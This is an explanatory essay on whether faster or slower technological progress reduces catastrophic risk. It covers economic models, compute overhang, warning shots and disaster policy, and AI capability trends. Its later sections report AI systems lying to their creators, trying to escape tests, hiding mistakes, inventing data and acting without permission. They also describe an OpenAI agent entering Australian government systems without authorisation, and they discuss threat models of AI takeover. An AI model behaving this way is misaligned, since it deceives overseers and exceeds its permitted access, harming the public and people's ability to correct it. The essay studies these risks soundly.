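Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advanced technology could make the world safe because people buy more safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, while staying alive matters more. A growing society therefore accepts rising risks at first, and later gives up more and more of its potential consumption to reduce them. They call this rise and fall in the hazard an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for inequality and pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that faster growth can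 mean "fewer years of risk overall" because society gets rich enough to prioritize safety sooner.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1, in which case there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. Many macroeconomic estimates of γ are between 1 and 2.

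In the worked example, γ is 1.5, today's hazard is 0.1% a year, and the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. If technology suddenly leapt forward by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is fairly small, and the example assumes that policy adjusts to the new technology immediately. If policy took ten years to respond, the harm from a sudden leap could easily exceed the gain.

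The assumption of good policy has attracted the most criticism. In a forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. This seems right, since the two superpowers that built most of the world's nuclear warheads were not poor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

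The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to the 2020 version, according to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*. He objected that consumption drives the risk in that version, but the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. The later version makes the hazard depend on technology, which seems to answer his objection.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that people could also flatten the hazard curve by spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the growth rate. This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, which is about speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. They don't oppose regulating particular technologies, and faster growth helps in their model largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. The abstract of their December 2025 revision describes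 the growth rate that minimizes risk as typically positive and possibly high. They contrast this with earlier studies in which stopping was perfectly safe, but the existence of a risk-minimizing rate also implies that growth can be too fast.

### When speed itself creates the danger

With transition risk, the yearly hazard may depend on how fast technology is advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make it proportional to vᶻ, where v is again the speed and the exponent z (ζ in their notation) is unknown. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2ᶻ and halves the number of years the crossing takes, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2ᶻ⁻¹. If z is 1, the total stays the same. Doubling the speed doubles the total if z is 2 and reduces it by about 30% if z is 0.5.

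The toy model works in almost the same way. For most of a slow crossing, the gap is 10/T, which is proportional to speed, so squaring the gap is like setting z to 2. If defences lag by a fixed amount of calendar time, the argument about speed is largely about the size of z.

With a good policy response, a brief acceleration also lowers total transition risk once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, provided that γ is no higher than 2 and the rest of the model meets fairly weak conditions. This result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't fit this assumption, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the overall effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous.

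### How much risk growth is worth

Safety isn't the only thing people want, so they might reasonably accept some risk in exchange for growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much. In the simpler of two models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society should keep going until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

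The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, because economists value a year of life there at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

If γ is 1, the left-hand side rises very slowly with income, so society should use the AI for 40 years, growing consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society shouldn't start.

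Jones made up the risk figures, and the main lesson is that the answer depends heavily on them and on γ. In the second model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI brings 10% growth, and only 7.1% if it brings infinite consumption immediately, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 30%, since people are then trading one risk of dying for another. *The Economics of p(doom)* gets a similar result when the risk grows with consumption. If γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

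Jones finds that a γ above 1 favors more caution about AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same assumption to argue for faster technological progress. They differ because people in Jones's model can't buy safety. They can only decide when to stop, so as they get richer they have more to lose and less to gain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let people spend their wealth on reducing the hazard. In Jones's models, a given amount of progress carries the same risk at any speed, so his results are about how much progress to pursue rather than how quickly.

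Jones acknowledges that it might be best to delay AI until safety research has reduced the risk. Tom Houlden explored this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code used to calculate the best length of pause. In the corrected results, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

### Waiting to find out

Delay can also reveal whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, so they should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

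In one example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and in that case the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it after a disaster. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

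The result that a better technology should be adopted more slowly comes from the assumption that damage grows in proportion to what the technology can do. Faster growth makes an irreversible disaster worse, and it also makes a short delay matter less compared with the enormous benefits later. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

The other important assumption is that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. This makes waiting very attractive, because waiting provides information without exposing more of the economy to the danger. The assumption might be reasonable for a flaw that researchers can find in a laboratory, but it is less so for harms that appear only after millions of people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that if people learn about the danger by using the technology,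 it may be better to experiment in a few sectors first.

They measure damage in lost output and assume the economy continues after the disaster, so their argument applies more directly to serious but survivable harms than to extinction. They also find that private companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly, so a slow crossing may require regulation even if it would be best for everyone.

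### How long to wait for better safety research

Suppose the transition to a technology carries a one-time risk that falls as safety research continues, while the world faces a background hazard that the technology would end. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety research raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the background hazard lowers the chance of surviving to benefit.

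For example, say the transition risk starts at 10% and halves every decade, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The best time to go ahead is after about 28 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 1.4%. The total risk, including the background hazard during the wait, is about 4%, compared with 10% for going ahead immediately.

In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom favors much shorter delays, usually less than ten years, because he counts the deaths of individuals. If the average person has 40 years left to live, the background hazard is about 2.5% a year rather than 0.1%, so it isn't worth waiting for a 10% risk to fall if it halves every decade. This is a reasonable way to weigh the interests of people alive today, but it doesn't show that speed lowers the risk of a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work.

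In his model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is between these extremes. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

### Whether a pause could make the crossing abrupt

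In the discussion so far, slowing down has meant lengthening the whole crossing. A halt might instead delay the crossing and then make it more abrupt. If researchers stop building more capable AI systems but engineers keep improving computer chips, unused hardware accumulates, which people call an overhang. When the halt ends, developers could quickly train much larger systems than before, so capabilities might jump. An overhang could also consist of better algorithms or other knowledge that people weren't allowed to use.

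Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts imagines a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that ends completely after five years. He points out that if progress then caught up at once, safety researchers would have had less time to work with the most advanced systems, and society less time to get used to each level of capability. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more broadly that trying to stop dangerous technology from spreading makes shocks much more sudden when they do occur.

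In the toy model, a pause can increase the total risk if capability catches up completely afterwards. A 40-year crossing without a pause carries a risk of 2.3%. If the crossing pauses for ten years at the halfway point and capability then grows at its old rate, the total risk falls slightly, to 2.1%. If capability instead jumps straight to where it would have been without the pause, the risk rises to 2.7%, or to 3.5% for a 20-year pause.

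In this version, though, the pause only gives defenders time to catch up with existing capability. If they also use the ten years to prepare for what comes next, and so cut the later response lag from ten years to five, the total risk falls to 1.6% even with a full jump afterwards. Supporters of a pause usually expect this kind of benefit. Opponents often reply that safety researchers can't do much without more advanced systems to study.

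It's also unclear how much capabilities would catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the outcome between full catch-up and progress resuming at the old rate. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and AI systems bring in money, attract researchers and speed up research. A pause would interrupt all of this, so extra chips alone probably wouldn't make up for the lost years. But a commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that if each new generation of chips is four times as good as the last, three generations during a pause would give developers 64 times as much computing power for the same money.

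History provides little evidence about whether pausing a technology creates an overhang. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger concluded that there were none, though he later accepted land speed records as a partial example. A commenter suggested the naval treaties between the world wars, which nearly stopped the building of battleships, after which the United States built aircraft carriers at an enormous rate. Heninger found data that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, but not for most other great powers, and the data weren't accurate even to within a factor of two. The Second World War is also a much simpler explanation for the ships. The lack of examples is only weak evidence against overhang, because countries have rarely paused an important technology and then restarted it.

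Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that racing ahead keeps progress smooth. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online companion to their book, they argue that even an AI system that needed a large share of the world's computers might discover much more efficient algorithms, and its successors could then improve very quickly. Training takes far more hardware than running a single copy, so finishing a training run frees enough computers to run many copies at once. They add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then set out to build far more computing hardware, which would make any later overhang larger.

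These replies weaken the case for racing, but they don't show that a pause would be safe. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that an overhang would make a pause harmful, and the second is that it would only make a pause less helpful than it seems. The second is much easier to defend. A pause that delays a catastrophe by five years has some value even if progress afterwards is unusually fast. Whether it also raises the total risk depends on how large the jump is and what people did with the five years.

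The way a pause ends probably matters as much as its length. An overhang does no harm while a limit on training holds, so the danger arises if the limit expires suddenly, a court strikes it down, or a rival country evades it. AI Impacts suggests raising the limit gradually, or requiring safety tests for large training runs instead of a limit with an end date. It also expects time to be most useful for safety research when systems are close to becoming very dangerous, because researchers will then have better systems to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. On that view, an early pause followed by a rapid catch-up could gain researchers some time early on but leave them with less of it later, when it would be more useful.

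## Whether smaller disasters come first and are heeded

The main argument that gradual growth is safer is that people can learn from failures along the way. Weak versions of a dangerous technology go wrong before strong ones exist, so the first failures do limited damage. People notice these failures, and institutions adapt before the stronger versions arrive. A warning event is a smaller failure that shows a larger one is possible.

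Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, is known for questioning the classic arguments about AI risk, which often involve one system going from harmless to overwhelming almost overnight. If AI instead improves gradually across many companies, he expects badly behaved systems to cause visible trouble while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Developers would also have commercial reasons to fix them. A cleaning robot that tears open the sofa to get at the dust won't sell, so companies have to learn how to give robots sensible goals to make them useful.

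*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes the same process for technology in general. Societies mostly allow innovation and respond to problems as they appear, so safety and capability develop together. Asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change have been hard to handle this way, but Nielsen thinks institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other inventions. He considers this the best reply to worries about AI-designed weapons, and he expects it to hold in the short term.

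Nielsen doubts that smaller disasters will prompt institutions to act in time for much longer, because this pattern assumes that capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Even experts can fail to foresee a new capability. Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers of the Second World War, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. The thousands of inventions that institutions have managed safely are also weaker evidence than they look. Hardly any of those inventions could have killed a billion people, so they show only that institutions cope with small dangers. Nielsen also points out that people who worry about catastrophe will mostly seem wrong in the short term, whether or not they are right.

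### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes that the first AI system with a given ability needs enormous computing power, but matching it soon takes much less. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what terrorists and criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

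Toner argues against Hendrycks and his co-authors, who want to keep dangerous AI out of such hands indefinitely. She asks us to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI has developed this way, though nuclear technology has not.

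The length of the buffer depends on how fast the cost of the capability falls. Suppose a capability first costs $1 billion to reach and spreads widely once it costs $100,000. The buffer lasts a little over eight years if the cost falls threefold a year, and four years if it falls tenfold a year. If the developer publishes the system or somebody steals it, the buffer ends almost at once.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the public release of the most advanced models and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Her ideas for using the time include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping the operators of power grids and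 water systems improve their security. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, and sort the possible measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. The buffer could be shorter than the time needed to respond, or a new technique could suddenly make models already on people's computers much better at hacking. She also excludes the risk that AI systems themselves take control. The first system able to do so could pose that risk before the capability spreads, so the buffer gives no protection against it.

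### Whether small failures have to come first

In most fields small failures greatly outnumber large ones, so it's reasonable to expect a small one first. But the public first learned of nuclear weapons when one destroyed a city. Whether a smaller disaster comes in time to serve as a warning depends on how long the technology is powerful enough to cause a disaster but not yet a catastrophe.

Shovelain and Turchin examined this in a model they drafted in 2018. Like the earlier calculation for cheap weapons, it assumes that each person poses a small risk and that the number of people grows exponentially. In one example, the accumulated probability rises from about 1.4% to about 99% in ten years. Making each person ten times less dangerous delays this by only about five years. They describe the number of people as doubling every two years, but in their plot it grows by a factor of about 2.7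 in that time. If it doubled instead, the probability would take about fourteen years to rise by the same amount.

They then suggest that the danger might limit itself, because smaller catastrophes become possible earlier than larger ones, and one of them could do enough damage to stop technological progress before anybody can cause human extinction. This limit doesn't depend on people learning from the smaller catastrophes. It fails if the number of dangerous people grows too fast, because many smaller catastrophes could then happen at once and add up to a global one. For example, several groups might release different viruses in the same year.

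A simple calculation shows how much the speed matters. Suppose that smaller disasters become possible at a tenth of the capability needed for a catastrophe, and that from then on they strike at random about once in ten years:

| Capability doubles every | Time between the two levels | Chance of a smaller disaster in that time | Chance of one at least ten years before the catastrophe becomes possible |
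|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 15% | none |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 28% | none |
| 5 years | 17 years | 81% | 48% |
| 10 years | 33 years | 96% | 90% |

A smaller disaster that protects people by stopping progress can happen at any time before the catastrophe becomes possible. If it protects them through what they learn from it, and they take ten years to respond, it has to happen at least ten years before then. A fast-growing technology might have more users and so fail more often, which would make a smaller disaster more likely but would not give people more time to respond.

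A disaster also seems unlikely to stop progress in the technology that poses the greater danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 forum post, points out that a severe pandemic could leave governments struggling to manage the harm while barely slowing AI development.

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares give a separate reason to doubt that small failures come first with AI. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, and they think a system able to take over would not make clumsy attempts that people could stop. A less capable system might still take the risk. In the forum discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant describes an AI that tries to take over with only a 10% chance of success, because it expects more powerful rivals to appear later. Its likely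 failure would give people a warning.

### Whether the lesson carries over

A small failure is useful only if the large one would work in roughly the same way. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before a system could kill everyone and the time after. They argue that researchers can safely test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second. They compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by temporarily putting him in charge of a town. He might behave well there because the townspeople can still remove him, whereas a real dictator could use the army to control the next election.

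Researchers could try to fool a weak system into believing that it has a chance to take over, but a system that falls for this is less capable than the one they are worried about. They could also study the internal workings of today's systems, but they would then need a theory of how those workings change as AI becomes more capable, which nobody can test in advance.

If AI develops gradually, there may be no single leap in capability. Each generation would differ only a little from the last, and developers could check whether methods that worked on one still work on the next. This seems a good reply for most kinds of failure, but it is less convincing for behaviour that depends on having a real opportunity. A system may behave the same way through twenty generations and differently in the twenty-first, when it can first expect to succeed. A review on Lawfare lists what happens before the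 first superhuman AI among the questions Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

People also have to find the cause of a failure before they can learn from it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers were able to identify the probable causes, including damaged wiring and an atmosphere of pure oxygen, and redesign the spacecraft because they understood it well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which usually respond to strange behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, though its cause may remain.

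### Whether anybody recognizes the warning

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 followed warnings that closely resembled it. In 1983, tests of a new reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. An accident at another reactor of this type, near Leningrad in 1975, had already pointed to related weaknesses. The designers knew about the problem but did not correct it in existing reactors or explain it properly to the operators. When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods probably helped set off the explosion.

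A warning can also be ambiguous. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions an event would have to meet to bring about strong limits on AI. Among other things, it has to come early enough, shock people, happen suddenly, surprise those who doubted the danger and look as if AI caused it. A pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped somebody design the virus, since they still can't agree on where COVID-19 came from. The AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations or might choose not to disclose them.

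Whether a disaster is heeded seems to depend more on how much it disrupts ordinary life than on how much it worries experts. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

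### What governments did after the Cuban crisis, Chernobyl and COVID-19

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, and it was working by the end of August. That month, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis helped bring about the treaty, but public alarm about fallout had been growing since the Castle Bravo test in 1954, and scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth.

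Both measures worked as intended. The hotline made it easier for leaders to talk in an emergency, and the treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not join it and still tested in the atmosphere. But the three signatories moved their tests underground, and the world's stock of warheads grew for another 23 years. Governments had dealt with the harm voters had noticed, which was fallout in their milk, but not with the much larger danger of the weapons themselves.

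The response to Chernobyl was faster. Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents and the other arranging emergency help. They could move quickly because, as with the ozone treaty, negotiators had earlier work to draw on. The International Atomic Energy Agency had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An agreement on the safety of nuclear plants took until 1994, and it leaves regulation to each country.

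COVID-19 is a less encouraging case. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, South Korea changed its laws so that officials could approve new tests in an emergency. In 2020 it was testing on a large scale within weeks. The United States and Britain received the two highest scores in an international index of preparedness a few months before the pandemic, but both suffered very heavy losses. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi*, early warning signs existed, and the Lancet Commission later called the world's response a "massive global failure".

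The Covid-19 pandemic should have been a warning about worse ones. It caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, but *Warning shots for AI existential risk* finds that governments have since done surprisingly little of what would help, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning the air in buildings. Yudkowsky and Soares write that research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, even though many people suspect that such research caused the pandemic. They think the issue may now be harder to deal with because it has become partisan. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but left its rules on sharing pathogen samples for later negotiations.

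### Research on whether disasters change policy

Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues tested whether countries learn from more ordinary disasters. They compared the number and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries with changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk over eight years. Countries that had suffered more did not generally improve their policies more. But countries with similar disasters differed a lot in how their policies changed, so some do seem to learn.

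Voters may be part of the reason that governments don't heed smaller disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A politician who wants to win the next election therefore has little reason to act on even a clear warning.

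Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster reliably attracts attention, but that attention alone often changes little. Lasting change was more likely when organized experts already had proposals to promote. American seismologists and engineers had campaigned for earthquake safety for years and could use each earthquake to make their case, but nobody did the same for hurricanes.

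These studies may not apply directly to catastrophes. Floods and hurricanes happen often and rarely threaten a whole country, so people may tolerate them more readily than a near miss that could have killed millions. But a government that ignores repeated disasters seems unlikely to pay more attention to one that has never happened.

### When a warning makes things worse

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb project, although Germany never came close to building a bomb. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. If a warning shows that a technology is powerful as well as dangerous, a government with rivals may conclude that it should develop the technology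 first.

Warnings can also reach the wrong people. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become interested in biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make. Other warnings lead to action against the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of US officials who already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a reason to invade Iraq.

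A disaster involving AI might increase demand for AI. After discovering that hackers had misused its models, Anthropic explained why it kept developing them by saying that the same abilities were crucial for cyber defence. This may well be correct, but the company could give the same answer after a much worse attack. Similarly, Ukraine's general staff credits ground robots with reducing its soldiers' casualties by up to 30%, so footage of armed robots is as likely to make other armies want them as to make people want a ban.

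A series of small warnings may also make people less concerned. In 2010, some people expected that an AI caught lying to its creators or trying to escape would alarm the whole world. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI systems had done both in laboratory tests by 2025, and describe the response as "a collective shrug". Each case was only a little worse than the last, and critics could always reply that the test was artificial. A gradual crossing makes such a muted response more likely, which counts against the idea that gradual crossings are safer because they come with more warnings. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that a worsening information environment may leave societies less able to notice warnings, though that is harder to measure.

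Small warnings sometimes lead to useful institutions. In 1988, a computer worm spread much further than its author intended and disabled thousands of machines. The US Department of Defense responded within weeks by setting up the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The team was cheap to set up and threatened nobody's business, unlike a limit on AI development.

### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

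By 2025 the failures were also happening outside laboratories. Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign carried out mostly by an AI agent, a system that performs tasks by itself. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal large amounts of private data. In both cases, people misused AI to cause harm deliberately.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI also published six reports of unprompted misbehaviour, in which its models hid mistakes, invented data or acted without permission during training and testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The company promised to disclose such cases more systematically, and said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*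 (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety problems.

A month later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

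The most consequential incident so far took place in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into four government systems without permission, including a website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says this was unintentional. It discovered the breach only because it was reviewing past activity after another incident in July. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects the dates from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

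| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gained access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovered it | about 60 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public government inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency informed Australia's national cyber security service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 10 November | The government accepted 18 recommendations from a review | 145 |

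OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government was slow too, since the agency waited twelve days before asking for details.

Within days of the news, Australian ministers were considering compulsory reporting of breaches as part of AI laws due to start in 2027 (*Australia steps up response to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). In November they announced a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). Some headlines went further than the review, which recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the government is examining a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents and has not published the review's findings.

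This substantial reaction suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic about whether governments would respond to a fairly small incident. The reaction was probably stronger because the breach involved a foreign company and a public service that almost every Australian uses, whereas the earlier laboratory tests involved neither.

Whether the response will work is less clear. A reporting deadline would have shortened the four weeks or so between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the two months before that, when the company didn't know what its agent had done. Finding such behaviour sooner requires better monitoring. The reforms will also take time, and a dangerous capability that doubled every six months would grow about fourfold between the breach and a law that took effect in mid-2027.

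## How dangerous AI capabilities have arrived so far

The length of software task that the best AI systems can finish has lately doubled in less than four months. This growth is fast but not necessarily abrupt, and researchers have argued for years about whether AI systems gain abilities smoothly or all at once.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance while models above a certain size did well. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and then improved sharply.

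A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring rule often created the jump. The arithmetic tests gave credit only when the whole answer was right. A model that gets each token right with probability p gets an L-token answer right with a probability of about pᴸ. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 59%. The chance of completing an attack with many steps rises abruptly for the same reason. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead, performance improved fairly steadily. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give either full credit or none. With a strict enough rule, the researchers could also make ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

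All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the graphs that show sudden jumps in capability, but a jump can still be real for an attacker. Software that exploits a security flaw usually fails completely if one crucial instruction is wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure an attacker's ability to write it. A finer measure is mainly useful for warning defenders early, and it may not always do that. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, fell below a particular value. This happened under smooth scoring rules too.

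### Trends up to December 2026

AI systems soon score close to 100% on most individual tests, after which those tests can't measure further progress. To avoid this problem, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. That November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

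Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years of progress, so this one would fall far short of its threshold. However, measuring jumps this way makes any step look small in a field that moves this quickly.

A bigger step came earlier. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149. They came out eleven months apart, but at 14 points a year, a 22-point gain would take about nineteen months. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed the gain. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

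Pretraining loss has recently started to fall much faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The improvement between February and November would have taken more than five years at the old pace. That is still less than ten years' progress, and it came as a change of slope spread over several models, similar to the change in speed records after the first jet cars.

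Thirteen models is a small sample, and a company that trained on more code would improve on this measure without necessarily improving as much elsewhere. Progress on broader measures has also accelerated, but by much less. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate that the pace of improvement for Anthropic's models on an internal index slightly less than doubled.

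METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Task length is how long the task takes people, which METR either times or estimates. METR published its latest results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

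METR had to build longer tasks to measure this. Its previous set, described in January (METR, 2026), had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took eight hours or more. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test.

The models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design tests for its own research, and its staff judged none good enough to use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Similarly, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

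In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He uses OpenAI's and Google's own data on real research tasks to estimate AI's time horizon, meaning how long a task would take a person if AI can complete it 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

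This is a serious objection to forecasts of when AI will replace researchers. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, which makes hacking more like the tasks AI does well. Laboratory biology is in between, since experiments produce results, but often only after days of skilled work.

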